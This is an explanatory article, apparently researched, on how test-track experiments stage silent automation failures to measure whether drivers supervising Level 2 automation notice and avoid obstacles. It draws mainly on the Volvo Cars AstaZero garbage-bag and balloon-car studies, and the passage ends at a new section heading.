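# Conflict scenarios in supervised automated driving: how test tracks measure the gap between seeing a hazard and responding safely

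## What is a supervising driver asked to do when the car drives itself?

Supervised driving automation steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver remains responsible, watches the road and takes over unprompted when the automation cannot handle a situation. In today's cars it usually combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the vehicle ahead, with lane centring. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, stage emergencies on closed test tracks to find out whether drivers do take over. In these experiments, some drivers hit an obstacle even after looking straight at it.

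In one such experiment, a car follows another along a rural road at up to 70 km/h while the automation steers, brakes and keeps its distance. After half an hour, the lead car swerves out of the lane, revealing a filled garbage bag about 60 metres ahead. The automation does not detect objects of this kind, so the car neither brakes nor warns the driver, and it will reach the bag in about three seconds. The instructions before the drive covered objects in the lane. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed 76 such drives near Gothenburg, some with the bag and some with an inflatable car. More than a quarter of the drivers hit the object. Researchers call the lead car's swerve a cut-out and the bag a conflict object, where a conflict is any situation that ends in a collision unless someone brakes or steers.

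### Whose job is it to watch the road?

The usual terms for dividing the work between driver and car come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). The 2021 edition was still current in July 2026. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both. At both levels the driver still watches the road and responds to whatever happens. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the entire driving task while it is switched on. Levels 1 and 2 are now jointly called "Driver Support Systems", to match the term "Automated Driving Systems" for Levels 3 to 5, according to the organisation's newsletter, SAE Update (2021).

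For a driver, the most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. An SAE chart in the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) states the Level 3 duty: "When the feature requests, you must drive." This signal is called a takeover request, and until it comes the driver may attend to something else. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, draws a similar contrast between "assisted" driving, which the driver supervises, and "automated" driving, in which people may take their eyes off the road and use a phone. Pipkorn describes United Nations rules for low-speed automated systems under which a driver who ignores the request has at least ten seconds before the car begins a manoeuvre to minimise the risk by itself, whereas the driver behind the garbage bag gets no request and has about three seconds. Pipkorn adds that the ten-second rule presupposes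 a system able to notice trouble more than ten seconds ahead.

A car that seems to drive itself can still be Level 2. SAE International assigns levels by the roles the design gives the driver and the system, not by what either actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, but is neglecting it. Likewise, a car that handles every bend and junction for a month is still Level 2 if its maker designed it on the assumption that a person is watching for what it misses. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it acts only for a moment, though a car at any level may have it. A supervising driver may well therefore be in a car that brakes by itself for some obstacles and drives into others.

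The automation level therefore defines what the driver should do, which may differ from what drivers actually do. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2019) write in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* that manufacturers have the right and the duty to specify proper use, while human factors scientists investigate how people depart from it in practice. Some drivers do depart from it, since US investigators of real crashes with supervised automation have found long stretches of hands-off driving.

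### When the automation does nothing

Pipkorn and colleagues separate two reasons why a driver may suddenly have to step in. A system limitation is a situation that the automation cannot handle and that the manufacturer has declared, often in the car manual. Their examples are an unexpected, undetected object in the lane and a curve that needs more steering torque than the system can apply. A silent failure is a malfunction in which the automation stops doing something it was built to do, without any warning or change on the instrument panel.

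A limitation and a silent failure can look identical from the driver's seat, because in both the car carries on. They differ in what the driver could have known beforehand. Drivers can learn about a limitation from a manual or an instructor, so an experiment with a limitation also tests whether they act on that knowledge. For a silent failure, they can be given only the general warning that machines break. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a driver who has read that the car may miss "objects on the road" cannot be sure whether that includes a particular bag at a given distance and in a given light.

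An intervention, in which the driver overrides the automation by braking or steering, can also be prompted or unprompted. Takeover requests, forward collision warnings and messages that the automation has switched itself off all prompt the driver. Without such a signal, the driver has to notice the need to intervene. Both limitations and failures can occur with or without a prompt. For example, a car that reaches the limit of its steering in a curve may or may not warn the driver.

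When Pipkorn and colleagues wrote, most evidence on how drivers respond after a period of automation came from studies of *unsupervised* automation, where a takeover request prompts the driver. Studies of silent failures were increasing, but there was little evidence on unprompted intervention at a system limitation, as in the garbage-bag case. Results from takeover requests do not transfer easily to that case, because a driver who hears an alarm does not have to work out whether the car will deal with the problem.

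### From the hazard to a safe outcome

The driver has to complete several steps between the bag coming into view and the car safely passing it.

| Step | In the garbage-bag case | How it goes wrong | Part of "monitoring"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking | The driver's eyes are on the lane when the bag appears | Eyes on the scenery, or closed | Yes |
| Recognising | The driver takes in a solid object in the car's path | The gaze passes over it and nothing registers | Yes |
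| Judging that one must act oneself | The driver concludes that the car will not brake or steer | The driver expects the automation to cope | On paper, but gaze does not reveal it |
| Acting | Hands go to the wheel, or a foot to the brake | The driver hesitates, or presses the wrong pedal | No |
| Acting soon enough and well enough | The car clears the bag and stays on the road | The driver steers too late, or swerves into something else | No |

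The order is partly a simplification, because a wary driver may take hold of the wheel before deciding anything. Still, it matches the standard account of how people process information, which Pipkorn sets out in four stages: we sense the surroundings, perceive what they mean, select a response and carry it out. All four stages draw on a limited supply of attention.

Even in ordinary driving, people can look at a hazard without recognising it. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) reviews evidence that people can fail to notice an object at the centre of their gaze. Accident researchers speak of "looked but failed to see" errors, which typically happen at a T-junction when a driver looks towards an oncoming motorcycle and pulls out in front of it.

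In a car without automation, a driver who recognises a solid object in the lane knows that they have to respond. Under supervised automation, the car might respond instead, so the driver has to predict what it will do and judge whether they need to act themselves. Even a fully attentive driver can get this wrong.

How long all of this may take depends on the time to collision, or TTC. It is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed, that is, the speed at which the gap shrinks:

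TTC = distance ÷ closing speed

The bag is stationary, so the closing speed is the car's own speed, and 70 km/h is 19.4 metres per second. At 60 metres the TTC is 60 ÷ 19.4, or 3.1 seconds. If the obstacle were a car travelling at 60 km/h in the same direction, the closing speed would be only 2.8 metres per second and the TTC at the same distance would be about 22 seconds. TTC is the time left before a collision if nobody changes speed or course. It falls as the car approaches, and its lowest value in an event, the minimum TTC, measures how near the car came to a collision.

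Three seconds is enough for a driver who has already made up their mind and tight for one who has not. To stop from speed *v* within distance *d*, a car needs a steady deceleration of *v*² ÷ 2*d*. A driver who brakes one second after the bag appears has about 41 metres left and needs 4.7 m/s², which is firm braking. After two seconds 21 metres remain and the car needs 9.0 m/s², roughly the most that a passenger car can manage on dry asphalt. Steering round the bag is the other way out, but that window closes too. One second spent waiting to see whether the car will react can thus turn a manageable event into a crash. (On the Gothenburg track an attentive driver could also have glimpsed the object some eight seconds earlier, from a crest in the road, before the lead car hid it again.)

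### In, on and out of the loop

Researchers often describe a driver's engagement with the word "loop", a control engineering term for sensing the state of a system, acting on it and sensing the result. Merat and colleagues, a working group of academics and manufacturers from Europe, North America and Japan, found that their own members disagreed on what the loop was. They start from three nested loops of driving. Drivers steer, brake and accelerate from moment to moment in the innermost loop. In the middle loop, they detect objects and events and plan manoeuvres over seconds to minutes. The outermost loop is navigation. Supervised automation takes over much of the innermost loop and leaves the driver responsible for detecting and responding to events. The driver still responds through the steering wheel and brake pedal, which they may not have used for half an hour.

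On this basis Merat and colleagues define three states:

- *In the loop*: the driver physically controls the vehicle and monitors the driving situation.
- *On the loop*: the driver does not physically control the vehicle but monitors the situation.
- *Out of the loop*: the driver does not monitor the situation, with or without physical control of the vehicle.

They add that these are parts of a continuum, and that a driver who can feel the car's steering forces while it steers stays partly in the loop.

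Physical control thus separates "in" from "on", and monitoring alone decides whether a driver is out of the loop. Merat and colleagues define adequate monitoring as both attending to the situation and understanding how it will develop, and the situation can include what the automation is doing. Read strictly, this definition covers the first three steps in the table.

The weakness is that one term now covers both attention and understanding, while researchers can readily observe only attention. Merat and colleagues note that studies have mostly measured where drivers look, because that is easy to do. Suppose a driver keeps watching the bag as the car approaches, hands in lap, sure that the car will brake. Judged by eye tracking, this driver is on the loop, but under the full definition the driver is out of it, having misjudged how the situation would develop. Treating the states as a continuum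 does not help much, because a single scale cannot represent high attention combined with low understanding. Physical control is similarly hard to define. Pipkorn and colleagues take hands on the wheel as its first sign, but point out that nobody yet knows whether the driver must also apply torque or make frequent steering inputs.

### The irony of automation

Older research on automation gave good reason to expect, before the track experiments, that supervising drivers would have trouble with the first step, looking. The classic paper is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the human operator to monitor the machine and take over when it goes wrong, and that people are bad at both. After about half an hour of watching a display that hardly changes, even a highly motivated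 person loses attention, and operators don't effectively monitor a system that has long worked acceptably. When they do have to take over, their manual skills have faded and they lack a current picture of the process, so if they must act fast, they do so with minimal information. The irony is that the better the machine performs, the less the operator watches it and the less prepared the operator is for the rare occasions when it fails.

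Not all of this applies to cars. A plant operator might need 15 minutes or more to get a feel for the process, whereas a licensed driver can assess an empty road at a glance, and most people who use supervised automation still steer for themselves regularly. Bainbridge's arguments about monitoring and, uncomfortably, about sudden failures apply better. Bainbridge held that the response to a failure that unfolds within a few seconds and without warning has to be automatic, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Bainbridge also doubted the old practice of making operators keep a log to hold their attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

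Researchers in aviation and process control found a related pattern, the first-failure effect. After a long run of faultless automation, operators respond very poorly the first time it fails, and typically do better at later failures, once they know it can fail. A track experiment can therefore observe only one true first failure per driver, and only after a drive long and smooth enough for the driver to trust the automation.

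## How is an automation failure staged on a test track?

To stage a first failure, researchers typically take every participant through the same sequence: a cover story, instructions about the driver's role, about 30 minutes of faultless driving, one emergency and an interview. Volvo Cars used this design for the garbage-bag drives at AstaZero, the test track near Gothenburg. Wiggerich's *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments* describes a version used on a track in Bad Sobernheim, Germany. The Federal Highway Research Institute developed this version as a possible standard test for cars on sale.

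### Before and after the emergency

Researchers cannot tell participants what will happen, so they give another reason for the drive. At AstaZero, they said they wanted to evaluate drivers' experiences of autonomous driving. In Bad Sobernheim, they said participants would try out a new vehicle and assess its use and comfort. Both explanations were true but incomplete. A research note from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, lists the presumed purpose of a study among the factors that shape what participants expect, along with incentives and exposure to several near-crashes. By mentioning "autonomous driving", the AstaZero explanation may have led participants to expect an autonomous car.

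The instructions must describe the automation's limits honestly without giving the event away, so that the experiment tests whether drivers act on what they know. Sixteen of the 76 AstaZero drivers read a two-page manual on supervising the car. The other 60 had half an hour of training, most of them between a day and two weeks before the drive, and the delay makes the training seem less like a preview of the event. The German participants read an excerpt from the manufacturer's manual, which told them to keep their hands on the wheel, pay attention and intervene immediately when the system reached a limit.

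The next stage is an uneventful drive. At AstaZero, the participant's car followed the lead car around a rural road circuit, taking about six minutes a lap, and the experimenters in the back spoke only to collect ratings, such as how sleepy the driver felt. The German course was only 1.6 km long, so participants drove 14 laps before the emergency, each time passing the spot where it would happen and finding it empty. A driver in this position learns both that the car can cope and that this particular road has no hazards, and the experimenters cannot separate the two lessons.

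After the emergency, the AstaZero participants stopped, filled in a questionnaire and talked through what had happened. Pipkorn and colleagues used one of the answers, a rating from 1 to 7 of how far the driver had trusted the automation to handle the conflict. Drivers gave this rating after they had hit or missed the object, so the outcome may have influenced it. The researchers revealed the purpose of the study only at the end and asked participants to keep it to themselves for a while. This was especially important because all the participants worked for Volvo Cars and could have warned colleagues who had yet to take part.

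### Why one surprise is all a driver can give

Drivers expect another emergency after the first, so staging ten for each driver would be much cheaper but would distort the results. *Effects of forward collision warning and repeated event exposure on emergency braking* (2013) measured this effect in a moving-base simulator, where the vehicle ahead braked critically. A collision warning had no effect the first time but a strong effect when the event was repeated. The paper's interpretation is that drivers at first reacted to the situation as it developed, whereas later those with a warning responded directly to the warning. An average over all the repetitions would have made the system look effective because of drivers who already knew what the sound meant.

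Engström, Ljung Aust and Viström found a similar change in a comparable braking scenario. With repetition, drivers released the accelerator much sooner but took as long as before to move their foot to the brake. So they saved time in noticing the problem and deciding what to do, which are the steps that experiments on supervised automation are meant to examine.

*Driver behaviour in unexpected critical events and in repeated exposures*, another simulator study, found that drivers did keep most characteristics of their steering between a surprise event and its repeats, though generally not of their braking. The only significant difference in steering was the time to collision at which it began. So repeated events may be good enough for studying how people swerve, but they are a poor guide to when they start.

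With one surprise each, every driver supplies one crash or one non-crash, and researchers who want to compare two displays or two obstacles need separate groups. The AstaZero drives compared two objects, with and without a requirement to keep hands on the wheel, which left 15 drivers in three of the four groups. In a group of 15, a single driver moves the crash rate by almost seven percentage points. Suppose that 30% of drivers crash and that a new display would halve this to 15%. The usual approximation for the number of drivers needed in each group is

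n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two crash rates and the constants stand for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It comes to 118 drivers per group, or 236 half-hour drives for one comparison. No track experiment of this kind comes near that. When groups of 15 show no significant difference, the measure under test may still be useless, modestly helpful or even quite good. Timings extract more from each driver than a count of crashes, which is one reason for recording them.

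Other designs give up some surprise to get more data. Pipkorn reports a track experiment in which 17 drivers met the same road-work zone three times, once after driving manually and twice after unsupervised automation that had issued a takeover request. Each driver served as their own comparison. Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015), in *Human factors evaluation of level 2 and level 3 automated driving concepts*, put 56 drivers through three one-hour sessions with lane drifts, some with an alert and some without. Even at AstaZero, the 16 drivers with the two-page manual had seen the car drift out of its lane a quarter of an hour before they met the bag. The researchers planned this to test whether an earlier lapse would put drivers on their guard.

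### Who is actually driving?

The experiment needs automation that drives faultlessly for half an hour and then fails on cue at a chosen spot. One way to achieve this is the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden experimenter performs functions that the participant attributes to the car. Pipkorn describes a Volvo rebuilt with a second steering wheel and set of pedals in the middle of the back seat, where the participant could not see them. From there, the "wizard" could drive the car while the participant believed a computer was driving.

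Accounts of the AstaZero drives differ on how much the wizard did. The first published account, from 2018, describes special test software that followed the road and kept the distance to the lead car, with a safety driver as back-up. Pipkorn and colleagues call the car a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle with a safety driver in the back seat. Either way, the car drove almost perfectly for the participant. The test leader certainly performed at least one of the car's functions by watching the driver's face on a screen, timing glances away from the road and triggering reminders to look ahead, following a fixed rule.

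Wizards also have limits. Streubel (2020) presents a study on a city motorway around Gothenburg in which the route alternated between stretches with and without automation because the wizard could drive for only a limited time. *Only trust a hidden wizard*, a study of pedestrians crossing in front of a remote-controlled vehicle, describes keeping the wizard hidden as crucial and sometimes difficult. Researchers still use the method. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) put experienced driving assessors in a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle.

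Wiggerich instead used a production car, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot. The results therefore concern a car that people can buy, but the researchers cannot make it ignore an obstacle, so they have to find a situation it cannot handle. The German test created one with a short following distance. If the driver failed to react in time, the Tesla issued a collision warning and began emergency braking, but too late to prevent the crash. This makes the German test a slightly less pure example of automation failure than the Swedish one.

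| | AstaZero, Sweden | Bad Sobernheim, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Near-perfect experimental set-up in a Volvo XC90 | Tesla Autopilot as sold |
| Top speed in the test | 70 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Lead car | Robot-controlled, same recorded path each time | Professional driver |
| Conflict object | Balloon car or filled garbage bag | Stationary crash target |
| Help from the car | None | Late warning and late emergency braking |
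| Comparison | Two objects, with and without hands on the wheel | The same Tesla, driven manually |
| Participants | 76 Volvo Cars employees | 39 local drivers new to driver assistance |
| Experimenters in the car | Two, in the back seat | One, in the passenger seat |

The German team hid its target in a tent beside the track because participants would otherwise have passed it about every two minutes on the short loop and guessed what was coming. After the last lap began, an experimenter waiting out of sight placed the target in the middle of the lane. A second experimenter drove the lead car, and a third sat beside the participant.

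Both teams needed objects that a car can hit without hurting anyone. The AstaZero balloon car is a target for testing automatic emergency braking. An older American project for NHTSA likewise used a "surrogate target" so that researchers could watch drivers approach a rear-end crash on a real track. The Volvo Cars team added the garbage bag because they expected drivers to find it a more realistic hazard than a balloon.

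Three cameras and the car's own sensors recorded what happened at AstaZero. The cameras took 20 to 30 frames a second, and a car at 70 km/h moves 0.6 to 1 metre between frames. The sensors logged when the driver pressed the brake pedal or applied torque to the steering wheel. Only the video could show the driver lifting a hand from their lap or changing expression.

### The geometry of a cut-out

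Pipkorn (2020), in *The automation effect*, explains that researchers like the cut-out because it was difficult for the systems then on the market and because critical cut-outs are rare enough to surprise people, although cut-outs in general are common in traffic. The lead car hides the object, so the experimenter can also control how much time the driver has by choosing when that car swerves.

At AstaZero, the object came into view twice. Drivers could glimpse it early from the crest because the road curved there, and the lead car hid it again only when the road straightened. Pipkorn and colleagues give most of the times in the following table. The distances for 8, 3.5 and 2.5 seconds and the entire braking row are calculated from a constant speed of 70 km/h.

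| Time to the object | Distance | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 11 s | 206 m | The object comes into view |
| 8 s | 156 m | The lead car hides it |
| 3.5 s | 68 m | The lead car begins to swerve |
| 3 s | 60 m | The object reappears |
| 2.5 s | 49 m | The object is fully visible |
| 1.8 s | 34 m | Last chance to stop at 5.5 m/s² |

The 2018 account puts the first sighting at 14 seconds rather than 11, a difference of nearly 60 metres at constant speed. Part of the difference may arise because the lead car slowed to about 50 km/h in some bends, or because the accounts use different criteria for when an object counts as visible. The discrepancy affects what one can conclude about a driver who missed the first view, which lasted about three seconds in one version and perhaps six in the other. The 2018 account also places the swerve about 20 metres from the object, which is one second's travel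 at this speed, but gives the participant about three seconds. Both figures can be right if the lead car was 20 metres from the object and the participant was following about two seconds behind.

The last row comes from the stopping-distance formula. A car travelling at 70 km/h, or 19.4 m/s, that brakes at 5.5 m/s² needs 19.4² ÷ (2 × 5.5), or about 34 metres, to stop. At its original speed, it would cover that distance in 1.8 seconds. A driver who first sees the object at a TTC of three seconds therefore has about 1.2 seconds (3 − 1.8) to begin braking, while one who waits for a full view at 2.5 seconds has only 0.7 seconds. The 5.5 m/s² figure is the limit Volvo Cars set for automatic braking in a companion experiment. In that experiment, the brakes came on at a TTC of two seconds and the car stopped just short of the balloon, which is consistent with this calculation. Harder braking would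 give the driver slightly more time to react.

A driver can still avoid a collision by swerving well after it has become too late to stop, provided that the next lane is free. A car that accelerates sideways at *a* moves a distance *y* in √(2*y* ÷ *a*) seconds, so moving two metres at a brisk 4 m/s² takes one second, plus a short delay before the car responds to the wheel. The German lead driver relied on this, starting to swerve about 15 metres from the target with a sideways acceleration of up to about 7 m/s².

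Here too, the 15 metres is the distance from the lead car to the target when the swerve began. The participant followed at the Tesla's closest setting, but Wiggerich doesn't give that gap in seconds. If the gap was one second and the lead car was just under five metres long, the participant was about 36 metres from the target at that moment, or 2.2 seconds away at 60 km/h. Stopping at 5.5 m/s² takes 25 metres, which leaves around 0.7 seconds to start braking. That is less time than at AstaZero, but the German drivers could see the target for longer beforehand because the track curved. It was visible at least ten seconds before impact according to the description of the scenario, or five to ten seconds before according to the discussion of the results.

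An observant driver can see the object well before the swerve, and so has time to question why a car is in the middle of the lane and to slow down or take hold of the wheel. If the object appeared only at the swerve, the event would mostly measure reaction speed. The early view makes crashes harder to attribute to human reflexes alone. For the same reason, Pipkorn insists on a baseline, such as a group driving manually. Without one, nobody can tell whether the automation caused a crash or the situation was beyond human ability.

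### Drifting, and failing in a bend

In a cut-out, the automation holds its speed and lane as the car heads straight for the obstacle. The driver feels nothing unusual through the seat or the wheel and can notice the problem only by looking through the windscreen. This makes the cut-out a good test of whether the driver understands what the car will not do. Steering failures give the driver other clues and test other abilities.

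The slow drift that 16 of the AstaZero drivers experienced is one of the gentler staged failures. The car slid into the lane to its left and, if the driver did nothing, steered back after 8 to 18 seconds. That is ample time to correct the drift, so slow reactions can hardly explain why a driver does nothing. The reason is unclear, because with no traffic and nothing to hit, a driver might reasonably wait to see what the car does, or take the drift for a deliberate lane change. A drift therefore shows how long people tolerate strange behaviour when it puts them in no danger.

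A steering fault in a bend gives the driver less time to respond. If the steering suddenly straightens in a curve of radius *R*, a car travelling at speed *v* departs from its course by roughly (*vt*)² ÷ 2*R* after *t* seconds. At 70 km/h in a bend of 300 metres' radius, a car whose side is 0.8 metres from the lane marking crosses it after 1.1 seconds. The driver can see and feel that something is wrong without much interpretation, so the response depends mainly on where the driver's hands are and how fast they can act. *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving* (2021) describes serious steering failures on a closed track, at up to 110 km/h, in a Jeep Cherokee with a prototype system modified to simulate hands-free steering.

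Many faults fall between a drift and a complete loss of steering, and results for one severity do not carry over to another. In a simulator experiment, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, 2020) found that how quickly drivers responded, how much that time varied and how they corrected all depended on the severity of the failure and the driver's mental load.

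### What safety and ethics rule out

A simulator can present any emergency, but on a track, as Pipkorn notes, ethics limit how critical the event may be. An ethics board approved the AstaZero experiments and the participants gave informed consent, though consent does not justify a real risk of death. The researchers therefore have to make every outcome survivable, even if the driver does nothing, which rules out solid obstacles, real pedestrians and traffic in the next lane. Drivers at both tracks could swerve left without meeting anyone, whereas on a rural road the same swerve could end in a head-on collision. At higher speeds swerving is itself dangerous, and the Jeep in the steering-failure study carried extra equipment so that the experimenters kept control.

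The other ethical difficulty is that a cover story withholds information that might affect a person's decision to take part. Researchers make up for this by explaining everything afterwards. They do not always need to lie outright. IEEE Spectrum's *Testing Trust in Autonomous Vehicles through Suspension of Disbelief* describes a Wizard-of-Oz study in which every participant signed a form stating clearly that a licensed driver would operate the vehicle. Many still assumed that the car was driving itself, and some had not read the form, so a signature did not show that a participant had understood it.

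The precautions also give participants reason to believe they are safe. A balloon car does not look much like a real one, and the experimenters in the cabin are calm and presumably would not risk their own safety. After the garbage-bag event, some of the AstaZero drivers who had hit the bag said that this was a controlled test and that a collision would probably not have been dangerous. That belief may be why they did not steer, or they may have thought of it only afterwards, when asked to explain the crash.

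A comparison group that drives manually towards the same target removes part of the problem, because the target looks equally fake to both groups. It does not remove the effect of trusting the experimenters. Participants may reason that no research team would put them in a car that runs into things, which gives those supervising the automation a reason to wait and see what the car does. Manual drivers have no such reason, because they are steering and braking the car themselves.

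## How many drivers crashed while looking at the object in the Volvo Cars experiments?

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports that 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. The paper covers three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, but the percentage excludes the 30 drivers in the first experiment, who could not crash because their car braked by itself.

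According to Victor and colleagues, the 21 drivers hit the balloon car or the garbage bag while looking at it. Pipkorn and colleagues later reviewed the video of the same 76 drives and found that all but one driver watched the road continuously for the last two seconds. They counted any gaze through the windscreen in the direction of travel, which is slightly broader than a gaze at the object.

The three experiments differed in several ways at once, which limits what a comparison between them can show.

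| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Instructions | Brief | Two-page manual | Half an hour of classroom training |
| Reminders to watch the road | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reminders to hold the wheel | No | No | For half the drivers |
| Earlier lapse by the automation | No | Lane drift | No |
| Object | Balloon car | Garbage bag | Balloon car or garbage bag |
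| What the car did about it | Braked at a TTC of 2.0 s | Nothing | Nothing |
| Crashes | Not possible | 5 (31%) | 16 (27%) |

### Experiment 1: the car brakes by itself

In Experiment 1, where the car braked by itself, six of the 30 drivers steered, only one of them before the braking began.

Some of the other 29 drivers would presumably have swerved in time if the car had not braked. The balloon came back into view only about a second before the brakes came on, so they had little time to act before then, and they had less reason to swerve once they felt the car slowing down. In Experiment 3, where the car never braked, the typical driver began to steer about a second and a half before reaching the object, and most drivers still avoided it.

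Experiment 1 is more useful for showing how people supervise when nobody prompts them. Eleven of the 30 drivers looked away from the path ahead for more than eight seconds at a time, and one driver was asleep, which is the loss of attention that Bainbridge predicted. The object first appeared 11 seconds ahead, was then hidden by the lead car, and reappeared with three seconds left. A driver who looked away for eight seconds when it first appeared would look up again as it reappeared. The researchers therefore had a fair reason to add reminders in the next two experiments and see whether drivers who kept watching the road would also avoid the object.

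### Experiment 2: a lane drift, then the bag

In Experiment 2, six of the 16 drivers did not correct the lane drift that came before the bag. Five of the 16 later hit the bag.

These five crashes are evidence against the idea that only the first failure is dangerous, because the bag was the second thing to go wrong and nearly a third of the drivers hit it. If all five were among the six drivers who let the car drift, they may never have recognized the drift as a failure. If some of them had corrected the drift, then noticing and handling one failure did not keep them from hitting the bag.

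The drift may still have helped a little. The closest comparison is with the 15 drivers in Experiment 3 who also met the bag and had no reminders to hold the wheel, but who had seen no drift. Four of them (27%) crashed, compared with 31% in Experiment 2. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a crash rate about 27 percentage points lower after a drift to one 36 points higher. The groups also had different instructions. If the drift made drivers more careful and the less detailed instructions made them less careful, the effects could have cancelled out.

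The kind of failure probably matters as well. The car corrected the drift without help, so a driver could reasonably conclude that the steering wanders now and then and corrects itself. That has no bearing on whether the car detects a bag in the lane and, if anything, encourages the driver to wait. In the simulator studies of repeated emergencies, where drivers did respond sooner after the first event, they met the same kind of event again. The Volvo Cars result is compatible with the idea that people may learn a good deal from a failure about failures of the same kind, and much less about others. Testing this would require one group that met two bags and another that met a drift and then a bag.

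### Experiment 3: sixty trained drivers

Drivers in Experiment 3 received more help. All 60 had classroom training, in which instructors explained the limits of the automation and gave examples of situations the driver would have to handle, including potholes and objects in the lane. The instructors also told them they could override the automation at any time by steering or braking. During the drive, all of them received attention reminders, and half also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

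Pipkorn and colleagues report that after a long glance away from the road, or repeated ones, the test leader triggered the written message "Driver inattention – Keep eyes on road" in the instrument cluster. If the driver ignored it, stronger versions followed, with additions such as a sound and a red icon. Experiment 2 had used a similar sequence with a friendlier first message and one fewer level.

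The hands-on-wheel reminders worked in the same way. If a driver in this half of the experiment let go of the wheel for more than five seconds, the message "Driver inattention – Apply steering" appeared, and after more than ten seconds it came with a sound. This was stricter than the European rules of the time, which required a visual warning after 15 seconds and an audible one after 30. Most US states did not specifically ban driving with hands off the wheel.

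Victor and colleagues conclude that the reminders were effective in keeping drivers' eyes on the path and their hands on the wheel. Shortly before the object first came into view, 28 of the 30 drivers required to hold the wheel were doing so. But 16 of the 60 drivers crashed, and those holding the wheel crashed about as often as the rest.

| Crashes in Experiment 3 | No reminders to hold the wheel | Reminders to hold the wheel | Total |
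|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon car | 3 of 15 (20%) | 5 of 15 (33%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Garbage bag | 4 of 15 (27%) | 4 of 15 (27%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Total | 7 of 30 (23%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |

Nine drivers who were required to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, and only two of the 30 had their hands off it just before the object appeared. So at least seven drivers crashed even though they had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and had been given half an hour of training on what the car could not do.

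Eight of 30 drivers hit the balloon car and eight of 30 hit the bag, but more of those who hit the car had tried to steer around it. Pipkorn and colleagues found that 29 drivers steered when they met the car and 25 when they met the bag. Since everyone who avoided the object steered, seven of the eight drivers who hit the car must have tried to steer around it, compared with three of the eight who hit the bag. Pipkorn and colleagues attribute this difference to the objects' sizes. Another possible explanation is that some drivers chose not to swerve because they thought the bag was not worth avoiding.

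### What the hands-on-wheel comparison can and cannot tell

There were slightly more crashes with the hands-on-wheel reminders than without, 30% against 23%. The difference amounts to two drivers, so nobody should conclude that holding the wheel is dangerous. It would be equally wrong to conclude that it makes no difference. An approximate 95% interval for the difference between two crash rates is

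(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the crash rates and n₁ and n₂ the group sizes. With 9 of 30 and 7 of 30, the difference is 7 percentage points, give or take 22. The data therefore fit anything from 16 points fewer crashes with hands on the wheel to 29 points more. Starting from a crash rate of 23%, the first would bring it down to about 8%, a large benefit by any standard, and the second would push it above 50%.

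The intervals are even wider for each object separately. For the balloon car, 5 of 15 drivers crashed in one group and 3 of 15 in the other, so the interval for the difference runs from 18 percentage points fewer crashes in the first group to 45 points more. For the bag, each group had four crashes, and the interval extends 32 points in either direction.

Pipkorn and colleagues also found no sign that drivers required to keep their hands on the wheel started steering sooner in the cut-out. Drivers with this requirement began to steer a median of 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, and those without it 1.6 seconds before, a difference well within chance. If hands on the wheel helped, one would expect earlier steering, because drivers already holding the wheel do not have to reach for it first. A large benefit therefore looks unlikely in this scenario, but a modest one remains possible.

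One reason may be that drivers could meet the requirement without steering. The video analysis counted part of one hand touching the wheel as hands on the wheel, and the car kept its lane so well that a driver could rest a hand there for half an hour without needing to steer. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver probably has to apply some minimum force to the wheel to stay involved in the driving. If they are right, a car whose driver has to do part of the steering might give a different result, because the experiment only required contact with the wheel.

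Other experiments give only limited support to the finding. Pipkorn describes two by Naujoks and colleagues, published in 2015 and 2017, which compared drivers allowed to take their hands off the wheel for 10 seconds at a time with drivers allowed 120 seconds. The two groups responded similarly to a stationary vehicle in one experiment and to a lane drift in the other. But most drivers kept their hands on the wheel even when they did not have to, so the groups' behavior differed less than their time limits. The drivers also received a takeover request, unlike those at AstaZero.

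The result also doesn't carry over to steering failures. When a car suddenly steers the wrong way, a driver holding the wheel may counter-steer by reflex, but one with hands in their lap has to reach for it first. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study with 32 drivers, measured this delay when the automation reached its limit in a bend. Moving the hands to the wheel added a stage to the response, steering reaction times were 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, and every driver left the lane towards oncoming traffic. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) in which drivers who ignored attention reminders then had to put their hands on the wheel. More of them dealt successfully with a silent lane drift. A hands-on-wheel rule may have other uses, such as making it harder to type on a phone. The Volvo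 Cars experiments didn't test any of these possible benefits, because they tested the rule against an object straight ahead.

### Did the attention reminders prevent any crashes?

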